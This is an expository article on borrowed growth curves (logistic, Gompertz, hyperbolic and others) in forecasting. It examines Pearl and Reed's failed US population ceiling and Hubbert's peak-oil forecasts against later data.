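# Growth curves borrowed from physics and biology in technology forecasting

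## What a growth curve assumes and what it means to borrow one

A growth curve is a formula that gives the size of some quantity at each moment, such as the number of people in a country, the mass of an animal or the number of cars on the road. Technology forecasters use growth curves to estimate how far and how fast a technology will spread or improve. Most of these curves come from the study of populations, chemical reactions, human mortality and radioactive decay. People have since applied them to oil production, hard disks, solar power and, in 2025 and 2026, the abilities of AI systems. A curve's functional form is its mathematical shape before anyone attaches numbers to it. A borrowed curve is one whose functional form a forecaster has taken from the field where somebody first justified it and used in another.

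Growth curves that are hard to tell apart in early data can give very different forecasts later. Suppose a new device has 1,000 users and the number is doubling every year. One forecaster assumes exponential growth, or growth by a fixed percentage per year. Another assumes a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, starting out nearly exponential and leveling off at a ceiling, here one million users. After five years, the exponential curve gives 32,000 users and the logistic 31,000, a difference that an ordinary counting error could hide. After ten years, they give 1,024,000 and 506,000, and after fifteen, almost 33 million and 970,000.

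*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then slow down. Two such curves with different ceilings can be identical until the lower one begins to slow, so even error-free observations made before then cannot distinguish them. Forecasters who disagree at that stage disagree about the process behind the data. A curve's generating assumption is a claim about that process from which the curve can be derived.

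Forecasters fit a functional form by choosing the parameter values that bring its curve closest to the data they have. They extrapolate by reading the fitted curve at dates beyond those data. In a hindcast, they test the curve by fitting it to early data only and comparing it with later data.

Five functional forms recur in technology forecasting, and each follows in a few lines from the assumption behind it. N is the size of the quantity, t is time, and dN/dt is the amount N gains per unit of time.

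### Exponential growth

The assumption is that every unit already present adds the same amount per year, so that total growth is proportional to size:

dN/dt = rN

Dividing by N and integrating gives ln N = rt + constant, or

N = N₀e^(rt)

where N₀ is the size at time zero and r is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every ln 2/r years, whatever size it has reached. At 5 percent a year that is about 14 years.

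This was originally a claim about human populations. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population grows this way, and the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst gave the reason in an 1845 memoir, translated in Shulman's *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (1997). If 1,000 people become 2,000 in 25 years, Verhulst reasoned, nothing prevents those 2,000 from becoming 4,000 in the next 25. The argument works as long as new members reproduce as readily as old ones and nothing they need runs short. Verhulst thought such conditions were exceptional. His example was the early United States, with its vast and fertile territory, and the census returns from 1790 to 1840 show the population multiplying by about 2.1 every 25 years.

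### The logistic curve

Verhulst's next step was to ask what happens once good land becomes hard to find. He let the percentage growth rate fall as the population rose, and he chose the simplest way for it to fall, a straight line. In modern notation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the ceiling. When N is small the percentage growth rate is close to r; when N reaches K it is zero. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio of used room to unused room, N/(K − N). That ratio grows exponentially at rate r, and rearranging for N gives

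N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which N equals half of K. This date is also the inflection point, the moment when absolute growth is fastest. The reason is that rN(1 − N/K), plotted against N, is a parabola which touches zero at N = 0 and N = K and peaks midway. The second half of the curve mirrors the first.

That symmetry is a strong assumption. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.4/r, or a little over six of the early doubling times, so a forecaster who accepts the logistic curve and knows how fast a technology took off has also fixed how long the main part of its rise will last. The statistician G. Udny Yule pointed out in 1925 that the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the start, so a quantity whose percentage growth rate climbs steadily cannot be following one.

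The logistic holds only if the ceiling stays fixed and each addition lowers the growth rate by the same amount. Verhulst conceded that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about the slowdown and that he had picked the simplest. The biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920 while working on the United States population. They assumed that growth is proportional both to the existing population and to the land's unused capacity to support more people, which leads to the same equation.

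Chemists had reached the logistic curve through a different problem. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces its use in the 1880s for autocatalytic reactions, in which the product speeds up its own formation while the supply of raw material stays fixed. A chemist who knows how much raw material went into the vessel has a good idea of K before the reaction begins, whereas a demographer can't directly measure how many people a country can support.

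### The Gompertz growth curve

In the Gompertz curve the percentage growth rate shrinks by a fixed proportion in each period. If it falls from 40 to 20 percent in one year, it must fall to 10 percent in the next:

dN/dt = re^(−bt)N

where b sets how quickly the growth rate decays. Integrating gives

N = N₀ exp((r/b)(1 − e^(−bt)))

As time passes, e^(−bt) approaches zero and N approaches a ceiling K = N₀e^(r/b). The derivation does not assume any shortage of land or raw material. N levels off because its relative growth rate decays exponentially with time.

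In terms of size, the same equation is dN/dt = bN ln(K/N). Growth is fastest where ln(K/N) = 1, so the inflection point is at K/e, about 37 percent of the ceiling. The curve therefore rises quickly and approaches the ceiling slowly. If a technology grows fastest when it has 100,000 users, a forecaster using a logistic curve would predict a ceiling of 200,000 users, while one using a Gompertz curve would predict 272,000.

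Benjamin Gompertz proposed the formula in 1825 to describe how human death rates rise with age. According to Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, forecasters and biologists began using it for growth in the 1920s. Explanations for why growth should follow it came later. Laird (1965), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, found that it described tumours in mice, rats and rabbits, and interpreted this to mean that the time tumour cells take to divide increases exponentially. Gunnarsson, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth through an integrated imaging and mathematical modeling framework*, note that the same curve could also arise if cells kept dividing at full speed but a shrinking share of them divided.

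### Hyperbolic growth

Suppose that the percentage growth rate goes up as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest version it is proportional to size, so that dN/dt = N²/C for some constant C. Then 1/N falls at a constant speed and must hit zero at some date T, which gives N = C/(T − t). The general form is

N = C/(T − t)^k

with a percentage growth rate of k/(T − t), or equivalently one that rises in proportion to N^(1/k). At date T the formula gives infinity.

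If k = 1, the quantity takes 20 years to double starting 40 years before T. The next doubling takes 10 years and the one after that 5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years because each takes half as long as the last. An exponential with the same first doubling time would take 20 years for every doubling.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed a hyperbola for world population in *Doomsday*, reasoning that if people cooperate, a larger population is better at supporting itself and so grows faster. The curve holds only if every increase in population keeps raising the growth rate of the whole, with no delays or shortages to prevent it. No population can do this all the way to T, the date at which the curve becomes infinite. A borrowed hyperbola is therefore sure to fail before T, and the forecaster has to judge how long before.

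### Survival under a constant hazard rate

The last form describes a decline. The hazard rate, h, is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. If it never changes, the share S of the original items still surviving obeys dS/dt = −hS, and so

S = e^(−ht)

Half the items have failed when e^(−ht) = 1/2, which gives t = ln 2/h. This time is the half-life, and half of the remaining items fail in each later half-life.

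Physicists established this form for radioactive decay at the start of the twentieth century, and there the assumption is almost exact. An unstable atom that has lasted a thousand years is as likely to decay tomorrow as an identical one made this morning. Machines and people wear out, and when the hazard rate changes with age, engineers often use the more flexible Weibull curve.

The items must also be alike, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose a mixture contains equal numbers of two kinds of component, one with a half-life of one hour and the other with a half-life of ten. Every component has a constant hazard rate, yet half the mixture fails in the first 2.6 hours and the remainder takes another 7.4 hours to halve, because the survivors are mostly the longer-lived kind. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first half-life would badly underestimate how many components survive.

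### Borrowing a shape and borrowing a reason

A forecaster who applies one of these curves to a new field may borrow only its shape, justified only by its close fit to the data, or may also borrow the reason for that shape. Borrowing the reason means claiming that the same kind of process is at work in the new field.

Biologists first used the Gompertz curve as a borrowed shape. The review *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth* contrasts it with another S-shaped curve, which Ludwig von Bertalanffy derived from physiology. In the version that Gunnarsson and colleagues give for tumours, cells divide only at the surface and die throughout the volume, and the curve follows from the geometry. One can check von Bertalanffy's curve by looking at where cells divide. One can check a borrowed shape only by its fit, and a good fit is weak evidence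 about the process. Pearl and Reed opened their 1920 paper by admitting that no fitted curve can, by itself, demonstrate the law behind the change it describes. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from processes they had chosen and found, as Sandberg and colleagues report, that closeness of fit was a poor guide to which model had produced the data.

Borrowing the explanation behind a curve gives the forecaster more to work with. Cramer calls the introduction of mobile telephones an autocatalytic process, like some chemical reactions. If that is right, existing owners must draw in new ones, and there must be a limited pool of people left to join. The forecaster can investigate both without drawing a curve. The explanation may also supply a ceiling that doesn't come from the data, just as the size of a population limits how many people an epidemic can infect.

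A small experiment by Sandberg and colleagues gives modest support to the idea that knowing something about the process improves a forecast. They drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The support is only modest because the estimates scattered more widely with the growth rate supplied (a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.14), and because the method assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the true ceiling.

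A reason for expecting an S-shaped curve can also be correct but too general to show how growth will continue. The same paper describes two simulated epidemics in a population with a small group of 10 percent and a large group of 90 percent. In one epidemic, most of the large group is immune. In the other, none of it is, but its members take ten days to become infectious. Both epidemics spread by contagion, so the reason for expecting an S-shaped curve applies equally well to both. Their case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days, then diverge sharply. New technologies may pose the same difficulty if early enthusiasts behave differently from everyone else, because the early data come entirely from the enthusiasts.

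Hindcasts are the natural check on either kind of borrowing, and S-shaped curves tend to do poorly on them. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the early part of a simulated outbreak, moving the cut-off date forward step by step, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the cut-off date until the outbreak reached its real inflection point. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so early estimates of the ceiling drift towards about twice the present level. A forecaster who makes such a fit will tend to conclude that growth is about to slow, whether or not it is. Fitting the same curve to the finished outbreak hides this problem, because the data then include the slowdown.

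## Raymond Pearl's logistic curve and the population ceiling the United States passed

Verhulst's equation went almost unused for three quarters of a century. In his 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, which Shulman excerpts, G. Udny Yule said this was because Verhulst was ahead of his time and the data of the 1840s were inadequate to test his idea. Verhulst's own ceilings support this explanation. He drew his curve through the Belgian population of 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a ceiling of 6.6 million. In 1847 he changed the term that describes the slowdown and got 9.5 million. A later textbook writer repeated the calculation with newer counts and got 13.7 million. Verhulst's ceiling for France was 40 million. Cramer notes that by 2003 France had 58.7 million people and Belgium 10.2 million.

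### The 1920 curve

Raymond Pearl directed the Department of Biometry and Vital Statistics at Johns Hopkins University, and Lowell Reed, a mathematician by training, was his deputy. They had not heard of Verhulst and began with a practical problem. Governments counted people every ten years, but anyone calculating a death rate needed population figures for the years between. Census offices usually assumed that the population grew by the same number of people each year, or by the same percentage. Pearl and Reed thought both methods grossly inaccurate for the United States over any long period.

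Pearl and Reed tried several purely empirical formulas, then looked for a law of population growth. They reasoned that a country's population must eventually level off because its area is fixed. To explain why growth slows, they argued that people in a thinly settled country have large families, urge friends abroad to join them and attract strangers by their evident prosperity, and that all of this weakens as the unused means of subsistence run down.

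This argument gives a reason to expect a ceiling but no way to work out how high it is. Pearl and Reed got the number from the census. They had thirteen counts, from 3.9 million people in 1790 to 92.0 million in 1910, and they chose the curve's three constants so that it passed exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. With N in millions and t in years since 1780, the result was

N = 197.27/(1 + 67.32e^(−0.03134t))

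The other ten counts all lie within 3.3 percent of this curve, which is a very good fit for a formula with three constants. The curve has a ceiling of 197 million and an inflection point in 1914, four years after the last count Pearl and Reed used, so they had no data from the half in which growth slows. Their ceiling was 2.1 times the latest count. Early logistic fits drift towards a ceiling of twice the latest count, and Pearl and Reed could not rule out from the 1920 fit that theirs had done the same.

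### The forecast against the census

In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), Pearl, Reed and Kish compared the curve with three new censuses and printed its values up to 2100. The table below lists those values beside the census counts, in millions. The counts from 1960 onward include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1 percent. The last column gives the forecasts from a second curve the three men fitted in 1940.

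| Year | Census count | 1920 curve | Error of 1920 curve | 1940 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | +1.6% | |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | −0.3% | |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | +3.7% | |
| 1950 | 150.7 | 148.7 | −1.3% | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | −11% | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | −17% | 160.4 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | −23% | 166.3 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | −34% | 174.3 |
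| 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 | −43% | 178.8 |

The United States passed the supposed ceiling in about 1967, when the curve still gave a population below 166 million. By 2020 the population was two thirds above the ceiling.

The early success is less impressive than it looks, because a logistic curve is almost straight near its inflection point. A straight-line forecast that added 16 million people per decade, the gain between 1900 and 1910, would have missed the 1920 count by 2.1 percent and the 1930 count by 0.9 percent. The logistic curve did somewhat better than the straight line in all four censuses from 1920 to 1950, but in 1960 its error was 11 percent and the straight line's was 4 percent.

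The 1950 forecast was close partly by accident. The population grew by only about 7 percent in the 1930s, during the Depression, which left it well below the curve. It then grew by more than 14 percent in the 1940s and crossed the curve from below. The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve can only fall, so this faster growth was already strong evidence against the curve, even though the 1950 count was within 2 million of the forecast. In the 1950s the population grew by about 18 percent, or 28 million people, when the curve allowed for fewer than 11 million.

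When Pearl, Reed and Kish wrote, the preliminary 1940 count was 4.9 million below their forecast. They repeated Pearl and Reed's original condition that a population can be expected to stay on its curve only if no serious change occurs in the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions of its growth. If evidence of such a change appeared, they would fit a new curve. They did not know whether the 1940 count was such evidence or only a fluctuation, but as a token of good faith they fitted a new curve to all sixteen counts from 1790 to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million.

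The new curve fitted the sixteen census counts better than the old one, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million, but most of that improvement came from 1940. Its forecasts were worse for every later census, and the country passed its ceiling in the early 1960s. The refit had projected a permanently smaller population from one decade of slow growth. Pearl and his colleagues declined to say which curve would do better in 1950 and hoped to report back after that census. Pearl died on 17 November 1940, five days before the paper appeared.

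Their condition did more to protect the theory than to guide the forecast, because economic and social conditions always change and it included no rule for deciding in advance which changes were serious. They looked for changed conditions in the 1920 and 1930 counts, the same numbers the curve was supposed to predict, and saw no sign of substantial change, even though Congress had imposed immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924.

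### From milk bottles to a country

Pearl believed he had found a law of growth. He and Reed wrote in 1920 that any real law of population ought to give at least a rough idea of the number of Americans a thousand years ahead, barring some cataclysm. Over the next twenty years he and his collaborators applied the logistic curve to yeast, fruit flies, cantaloupes and the population of France's North African colonies. The fruit flies lived in half-pint milk bottles, and their numbers rose along an S-shaped curve as the bottles became crowded. *Raymond Pearl '99*, an editorial published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine after his death, reports that Pearl readily admitted the curve might not fit humanity, but adds that it fitted the United States remarkably well from about 1800 to 1930.

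In a milk bottle, the experimenter sets how much space and food the flies have and lets none in or out, so the birth rate depends largely on crowding. None of this was true of the United States, even in the years Pearl and Reed used for their fit.

Birth rates depended on more than crowding. According to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*, American fertility had been falling since at least 1800, when the country held less than 3 percent of its supposed maximum population. Crowding across the whole territory cannot explain a decline that began so early. After the Second World War, the country had a baby boom even though its population was larger than ever.

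Migration depended on law and on events abroad. More than 33 million recorded immigrants arrived between 1790 and 1920, and net migration supplied about a third of the country's growth in the two decades before the First World War. Pearl and Reed expected migration to fade as the land filled up. But Congress cut it sharply in the 1920s, when the population was still more than 40 percent below their ceiling, and loosened the restrictions in 1965, when the population was about to pass that ceiling.

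Pearl and Reed fitted a theory of growth within fixed limits to a country whose territory more than tripled between 1790 and the 1850s. The number of people an acre could support also rose, as farmers adopted tractors, fertilizer and better seed. Pearl and Reed never measured the "unutilized potentialities" of the land separately from the curve, so they could not tell when these grew.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*, the population of the United States followed the logistic curve closely from 1790 to 1920 although it broke the curve's assumptions, and such cases wrongly led people to treat the curve as a universal law. Royama (2021), in *Logistic Law of Population Growth*, calls the classical curve an empirical law without a theoretical basis. That is slightly unfair to Pearl and Reed, who started from a hypothesis about the process but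 tested it only by fitting the curve to the population counts. Pearl and others also proposed a series of limits for the world population, and *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* reports that the population passed each one without pause.

### Feller's rival curves

Statisticians already had grounds to doubt how much a good logistic fit could prove, even for flies and yeast. In 1925 Edwin Bidwell Wilson showed that the logistic curve closely resembles the cumulative normal curve, which gives the share of a bell curve's area to the left of each point. Wilson was a determined rival of Pearl's, and *Raymond Pearl* (Kingsland, 1984) describes how he blocked Pearl's appointment to head a Harvard research institution in 1929. But Charles Winsor, one of Pearl's own collaborators, also wrote about the resemblance in 1932.

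In 1940 the mathematician William Feller tested the logistic against other S-shaped curves. According to Winley (2011), in *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth*, Feller chose several S-shaped functions at random, fitted each to S-shaped data from an experiment, and ranked them by the usual measures of fit. The logistic came last. Feller (1968) later summarized the argument in his probability textbook and named the normal and Cauchy distributions among those that fitted the same growth data as well as the logistic or better. The cumulative Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(t)/π in its simplest form, comes from a bell-shaped distribution with very long tails.

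These functions are similar in the middle but very different at the ends, so forecasters can't tell from data in the middle of the rise which one growth will follow. If a logistic, a normal and a Cauchy curve each reach a quarter of the same ceiling in 1900 and three quarters in 1920, they never differ by more than two percentage points between those dates. But the normal curve reaches 99 percent of the ceiling 34 years after the 1910 midpoint, the logistic after 42 years and the Cauchy after 318 years.

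Feller also pointed out that the tests in the logistic literature were too lenient. Researchers had found that both the height and the weight of plants and animals followed the logistic law, but these findings contradict each other if an organism keeps its proportions as it grows. Its weight then rises with the cube of its height, so if its height follows a logistic curve, its weight grows fastest at about 42 percent of its final value, not at the 50 percent a logistic curve requires. Experimenters who deliberately disturbed their bacterial colonies still got logistic curves. Passing these tests is therefore very weak evidence about the growth process.

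Feller's textbook contains a parallel from the study of accidents. One formula for how accidents are distributed among people follows from assuming that each accident makes another more likely. Major Greenwood and Yule had derived the same formula in 1920 from the opposite assumption, that accidents don't affect later ones and some people face more risk than others. Some researchers therefore took a good fit as proof of contagion, while Greenwood and Yule had meant it as disproof. Similarly, crowding, smaller families during the Depression or immigration quotas could each have slowed American population growth in the 1930s, but only crowding implied that growth would stay slow.

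Winley quotes Feller's conclusion that agreement between the logistic and observed growth adds no significant evidence for the logistic law beyond the plausibility of its derivation. Crowding may still matter, and in a bottle an experimenter can test its effect directly by adding food or space and seeing whether the ceiling moves. Pearl could have no such evidence for a country, so his argument there rested almost entirely on the fit.

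Winley also objects to the derivation itself. If each individual's chances of giving birth or dying depend on the actual size of the population, random variation makes the average population grow more slowly than the logistic equation implies. The average is exactly logistic only if those chances depend on the average size of the population, which no individual responds to. The discrepancy could matter for a handful of flies, but it is negligible for a country of a hundred million people and does not explain the failure of the American forecast.

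### The curve as a short-range tool

Pearl's curve is defensible as a tool for short-range estimates. In their 1920 paper, Pearl and Reed argued that even a purely empirical curve is useful for estimating the population between censuses and just after the latest one. By that standard the curve did well, staying within 4 percent of the census for forty years after its last data point. Continuing the percentage growth of 1900 to 1910 would have given estimates 5 percent too high in 1920 and 24 percent too high in 1940.

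Seattle Central College's *United States Population, 1790-1940*, a teaching dataset, also credits Pearl, Reed and Kish with great caution in their 1940 paper, since they would not choose between their two curves even for 1950. This defends the curve but not the ceiling, which was a claim about the distant future. Yule had suggested that a country that industrializes might pass from one logistic cycle to another, which would let Pearl keep his law when growth sped up again. A forecaster who allows for this can still describe the past as a series of S-shaped curves, but has to give up the ceiling, because the next cycle may begin before the population reaches it. Pearl, Reed and Kish still kept the ceiling and printed both curves as far as 2100, when the older one gives 196.7 million people.

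## Hubbert's curve and the peak of American oil production

Pearl and Reed could get their population ceiling only from their own curve. Oil forecasters have an advantage because geologists can estimate how much oil a country holds without looking at how fast companies pump it. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used such estimates in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) to forecast when American production would peak. He presented the forecast at an industry meeting in San Antonio, Texas.

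### The area under the curve

Hubbert treated the supply of oil, coal and gas as fixed. These fuels took some 500 million years to form, so the amount that forms while people are using them is negligible. American oil production had grown by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. That growth could not continue, because ten doublings from the 100 million barrels produced in 1903 would have brought production to 100 billion barrels a year, about two thirds of all the oil he thought the country would ever yield.

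He then relied on two facts about any graph of annual production. Production is zero before the first well and must return to zero when the oil runs out. The area under the graph is the total amount produced, because barrels per year multiplied by years gives barrels. The recoverable total therefore determines the area under the finished curve, but not its shape.

Hubbert based his total on an estimate by L. G. Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, that the country's land area would yield 110 billion barrels. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods were improving, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. Each rectangle on his graph paper stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles. Past production already filled a little over two. Production was still rising, and the last oil in old reservoirs comes out slowly, so he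 had to leave much of the remaining area for a long decline. He found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions without peaking in about 1965.

Hubbert also tried a total of 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion equaled eight more fields the size of East Texas, one of the country's largest, but it delayed the peak only until about 1970.

### From a hand-drawn bell to the logistic equation

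Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand, without an equation. According to Peebles (2017), in *Development of Hubbert’s Peak Oil Theory and Analysis of its Continued Validity*, he brought in the logistic equation in 1959. By 1982 he had worked out the reasoning in full. Let Q be the oil produced so far, Q∞ the total that companies will ever recover, and P the production per year. P must be zero when Q = 0 and again when Q = Q∞. The simplest polynomial that meets both conditions is a parabola:

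P = aQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

Hubbert's model is Verhulst's equation with cumulative production in place of population. Annual production is the slope of the resulting logistic curve, so it follows a symmetric bell curve. It peaks at aQ∞/4 when half the recoverable oil has been produced, where a is the initial growth rate and Q∞ is the total recoverable oil.

Hubbert's derivation used no information about oil fields except the two end points. He acknowledged that the real curve need not be a parabola and called his version an idealization. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* suggests a justification for the equation after the fact. Q can represent the size of the oil economy, including its equipment and customers, which drives growth, while 1 − Q/Q∞ represents the growing difficulty of extracting the remaining oil.

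Dividing the equation by Q gives P/Q = a(1 − Q/Q∞), so P/Q falls in a straight line as Q grows and reaches zero at Q = Q∞. A forecaster can plot annual production as a fraction of cumulative production, extend the line to zero and read off the total without a geological estimate. Hubbert wanted a method of this kind because other people's estimates of the total had risen quickly after his 1956 forecast, to as much as 590 billion barrels by 1961.

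But by estimating the total from production data, Hubbert gave up his main advantage over Pearl. In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the physicist Alfred Cavallo fitted logistic curves to American production up to 1961, with totals set from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The curves explained between 99.46 and 99.91 percent of the variation in the data. The lowest total gave the best fit and put the peak in 1964, even though the industry then had enough idle wells to raise output by half.

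Hubbert had better evidence in the record of discoveries. Companies must find oil before they can pump it, and since 1925 cumulative production had trailed cumulative discoveries by about ten and a half years. Discoveries had peaked in the mid-1950s, so he could expect production to peak in the late 1960s. The argument relied on a lag he could measure and needed only a short extrapolation.

The date was also easier to forecast than the total. On a logistic curve with a given starting level and early growth rate, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by only about one early doubling time, which was roughly ten years for American oil. It also doubles the peak rate of production. A forecaster with a poor estimate of the total can therefore get the date nearly right and the peak rate badly wrong. For example, in 1956 Hubbert expected natural gas production to peak in about 1970 at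 14 trillion cubic feet a year, but it reached its first peak in 1973, at 22.6 trillion.

### What happened after the forecast

The table compares the 1956 forecasts with the outcomes. The American figures up to 2021 come from Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023), and most of the world figures come from *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*. The figure for 2025 comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country in 2025* (2026).

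| | 1956 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US peak year | 1965 or 1970 | 1970, but output passed that peak in 2018 |
| US peak output (billion barrels a year) | 2.7 or 3.0 | 3.5 in 1970, about 5.0 in 2025 |
| US total (billion barrels) | 150 or 200 | 239 produced by 2021 |
| World peak year | about 2000 | output still rising in 2018 |
| World peak output (billion barrels a year) | 12.5 | passed in 1966; 35 in 2016 |
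| World total (billion barrels) | 1,250 | passed in 2011 |

American oil production peaked in 1970, matching the higher of Hubbert's two curves. Output then fell to 1.8 billion barrels a year by 2008, with an interruption in the late 1970s when new Alaskan fields came into production. Many people took this as confirmation of the whole theory. Deming recalls that a 1990 National Academy of Sciences tribute to Hubbert called it a mathematical proof.

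But the decline was much slower than the rise. Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, calculates that output in 2000 was 2.3 times what the symmetric curve implied. Alaska, which was not part of the 1956 forecast, supplied only about a sixth of the oil in 2000. Hubbert had expected something like this. He wrote that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil underground and that better methods would recover more. He thought this gain would probably come too late to move the peak but would slow the decline.

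Hubbert did not foresee that the decline in production would reverse. After 2008, companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure. This released oil from shale and other rock too tight for oil to flow through unaided. His total included none of this oil. He made a separate estimate for oil shale, but that is a different material, a rock that yields oil when heated.

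In 2025 the United States produced a record 13.6 million barrels of oil a day. According to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), the 48 contiguous states produced 11.3 million barrels a day even without their offshore fields in the Gulf. That is about 4.1 billion barrels a year, well above the national peak of 1970, so Alaska does not explain the record.

By the early 1980s Hubbert had several ways of estimating how much oil the lower 48 states would ultimately produce, including one that tracked how much oil companies found per foot of exploratory drilling. They all gave about 163 billion barrels, and he put the uncertainty at around 2 billion. He thought geological surprises and new technology together might justify an estimate up to 20 percent higher, or about 196 billion. Cumulative production in those states is now well over 200 billion barrels.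 His methods gave similar results largely because they all extrapolated the same history of drilling, from before large-scale shale oil production.

### The world forecast

Hubbert had less data for the world as a whole. Weeks had put the Middle East's recoverable oil at 155 billion barrels, and Hubbert raised that to 375 billion, which he described as a rough order of magnitude. He settled on a world total of 1,250 billion barrels and assumed that output would peak at two and a half times its 1956 level.

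Output reached that level ten years later and kept rising. The outcomes in the table include liquids from natural gas, which Hubbert left out, but these are far too small to explain the difference. Later forecasts of a world peak were little better. According to Smil, a group of geologists placed the peak in 2000 or 2003, and one of them, Kenneth Deffeyes, gave the date as 24 November 2005. World production in 2018 was nearly 14 percent higher than in 2005.

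Deffeyes's date is partly defensible. Blair Fix, in *US Oil-and-Gas Production* on Economics from the Top Down, says that world production of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary reservoirs, did peak in 2005. Unconventional oil more than made up for the decline in conventional oil.

Even with more data, the estimated total of recoverable oil was too low. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* applied the straight-line method to world production from 1965 to 2016 and got a total of 1,740 billion barrels. Fitting the cumulative production curve directly gave 1,923 billion. That curve matched the data closely and implied a peak in 2001. But by 2016 companies had already produced 1,423 billion barrels and had proved reserves of another 1,707 billion, a total of 3,130 billion before any further discoveries.

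Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, had reached a more favorable result by applying Hubbert's method to data from a computer model of the world's oil. In the simulation, the method could estimate the total accurately as early as twenty years before the peak, while the geologists' usual approach, which judges unexplored regions by their resemblance to explored ones, gave totals that were too high. This is evidence that curve fitting can recover a total under suitable conditions, though experience with real data suggests that world oil did not meet them.

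### Ohio and Illinois

Hubbert's own 1956 examples gave reason to doubt that production has a single peak. To show that production returns towards zero, he presented the histories of two old oil states. Ohio's output rose sharply from 1884, went through three high points between 1890 and 1900, and then declined slowly.

Illinois had two separate oil booms. Glacial deposits cover most of the state and hide the rock beneath, so early prospectors had little to guide them. They found what they could in about five years from 1905, and output then fell for a quarter of a century. In 1937 companies began exploring with the seismograph, which maps buried rock by recording how shock waves travel through it. By 1940 output was about four times its earlier peak. A forecaster who fitted a bell curve to the Illinois record in 1936, when production was down to about 1 million barrels a year, would have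 concluded that the state's oil production was nearly over.

Hubbert estimated how much oil Illinois had left by counting the rectangles still available under its production curve. He predicted a third boom because some rock was unexplored and companies could flood old fields with water to push out more oil. Output rose again after 1953, mainly through water flooding.

For the country as a whole, though, he drew one peak. He later explained that smaller regions have more irregular curves, whereas a national total adds up thousands of fields whose irregularities tend to cancel. This holds for irregularities that arise separately in each field, such as a lucky discovery, but much less for a new technique, which can spread to many oil regions within a few years, as horizontal drilling and fracturing did. Even Ohio had another peak. Deming reports that it produced more than 27 million barrels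 in 2019, more than in its best year in the 1890s.

### Whether the second peak refutes the curve

Deming concludes that events since 2009 have effectively falsified Hubbert's theory, and that it was unsound from the beginning. Hubbert had admitted as early as 1941 that a production curve could have one or more maxima. Deming argues that a single bell curve has little or no predictive value if another peak can always follow. He also credits contemporaries who expected more oil, such as the industry economist Richard Gonzalez, who wrote in 1957 that better techniques and new discoveries would make totals of 150 to 200 billion barrels look conservative.

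Gonzalez was right about the total. But Deming goes too far in dismissing the forecast as nearly worthless, because Hubbert named the right year for a peak that was followed by 38 years of lower output. A larger estimate of the total would not have helped anyone foresee this decline. Cavallo calculates that with 350 billion barrels, Hubbert's model would have put the peak in 1982, at about 15 million barrels a day, but output that year was well below its 1970 level. Cavallo credits the success of the 1970 date to stable markets, fast-growing demand, cheap imports and a reasonable estimate of the oil that was easy to extract. When the easy oil could no longer keep up with demand, Americans bought foreign oil, so companies had less reason to develop the difficult oil at home.

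Defenders read the forecast as conditional. *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, describes it as a statement about what would happen given the rate of discovery, the technology and the total recoverable oil that people assumed at the time. On this view, Hubbert described conventional oil well enough, and the error was in the assumed total rather than the shape of the curve.

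The defence holds for the date of the 1970 peak but not for the shape of the curve. A larger total makes a single bell taller and moves its peak later, but it cannot produce a 38-year fall followed by a rise to a higher peak. Shale also cannot explain why output in 2000 was already more than twice what the curve implied. The only parts of the 1956 argument that still hold are the two facts about any production graph. They are true of a curve with any number of peaks, so a forecaster cannot use them to predict when the last peak will come.

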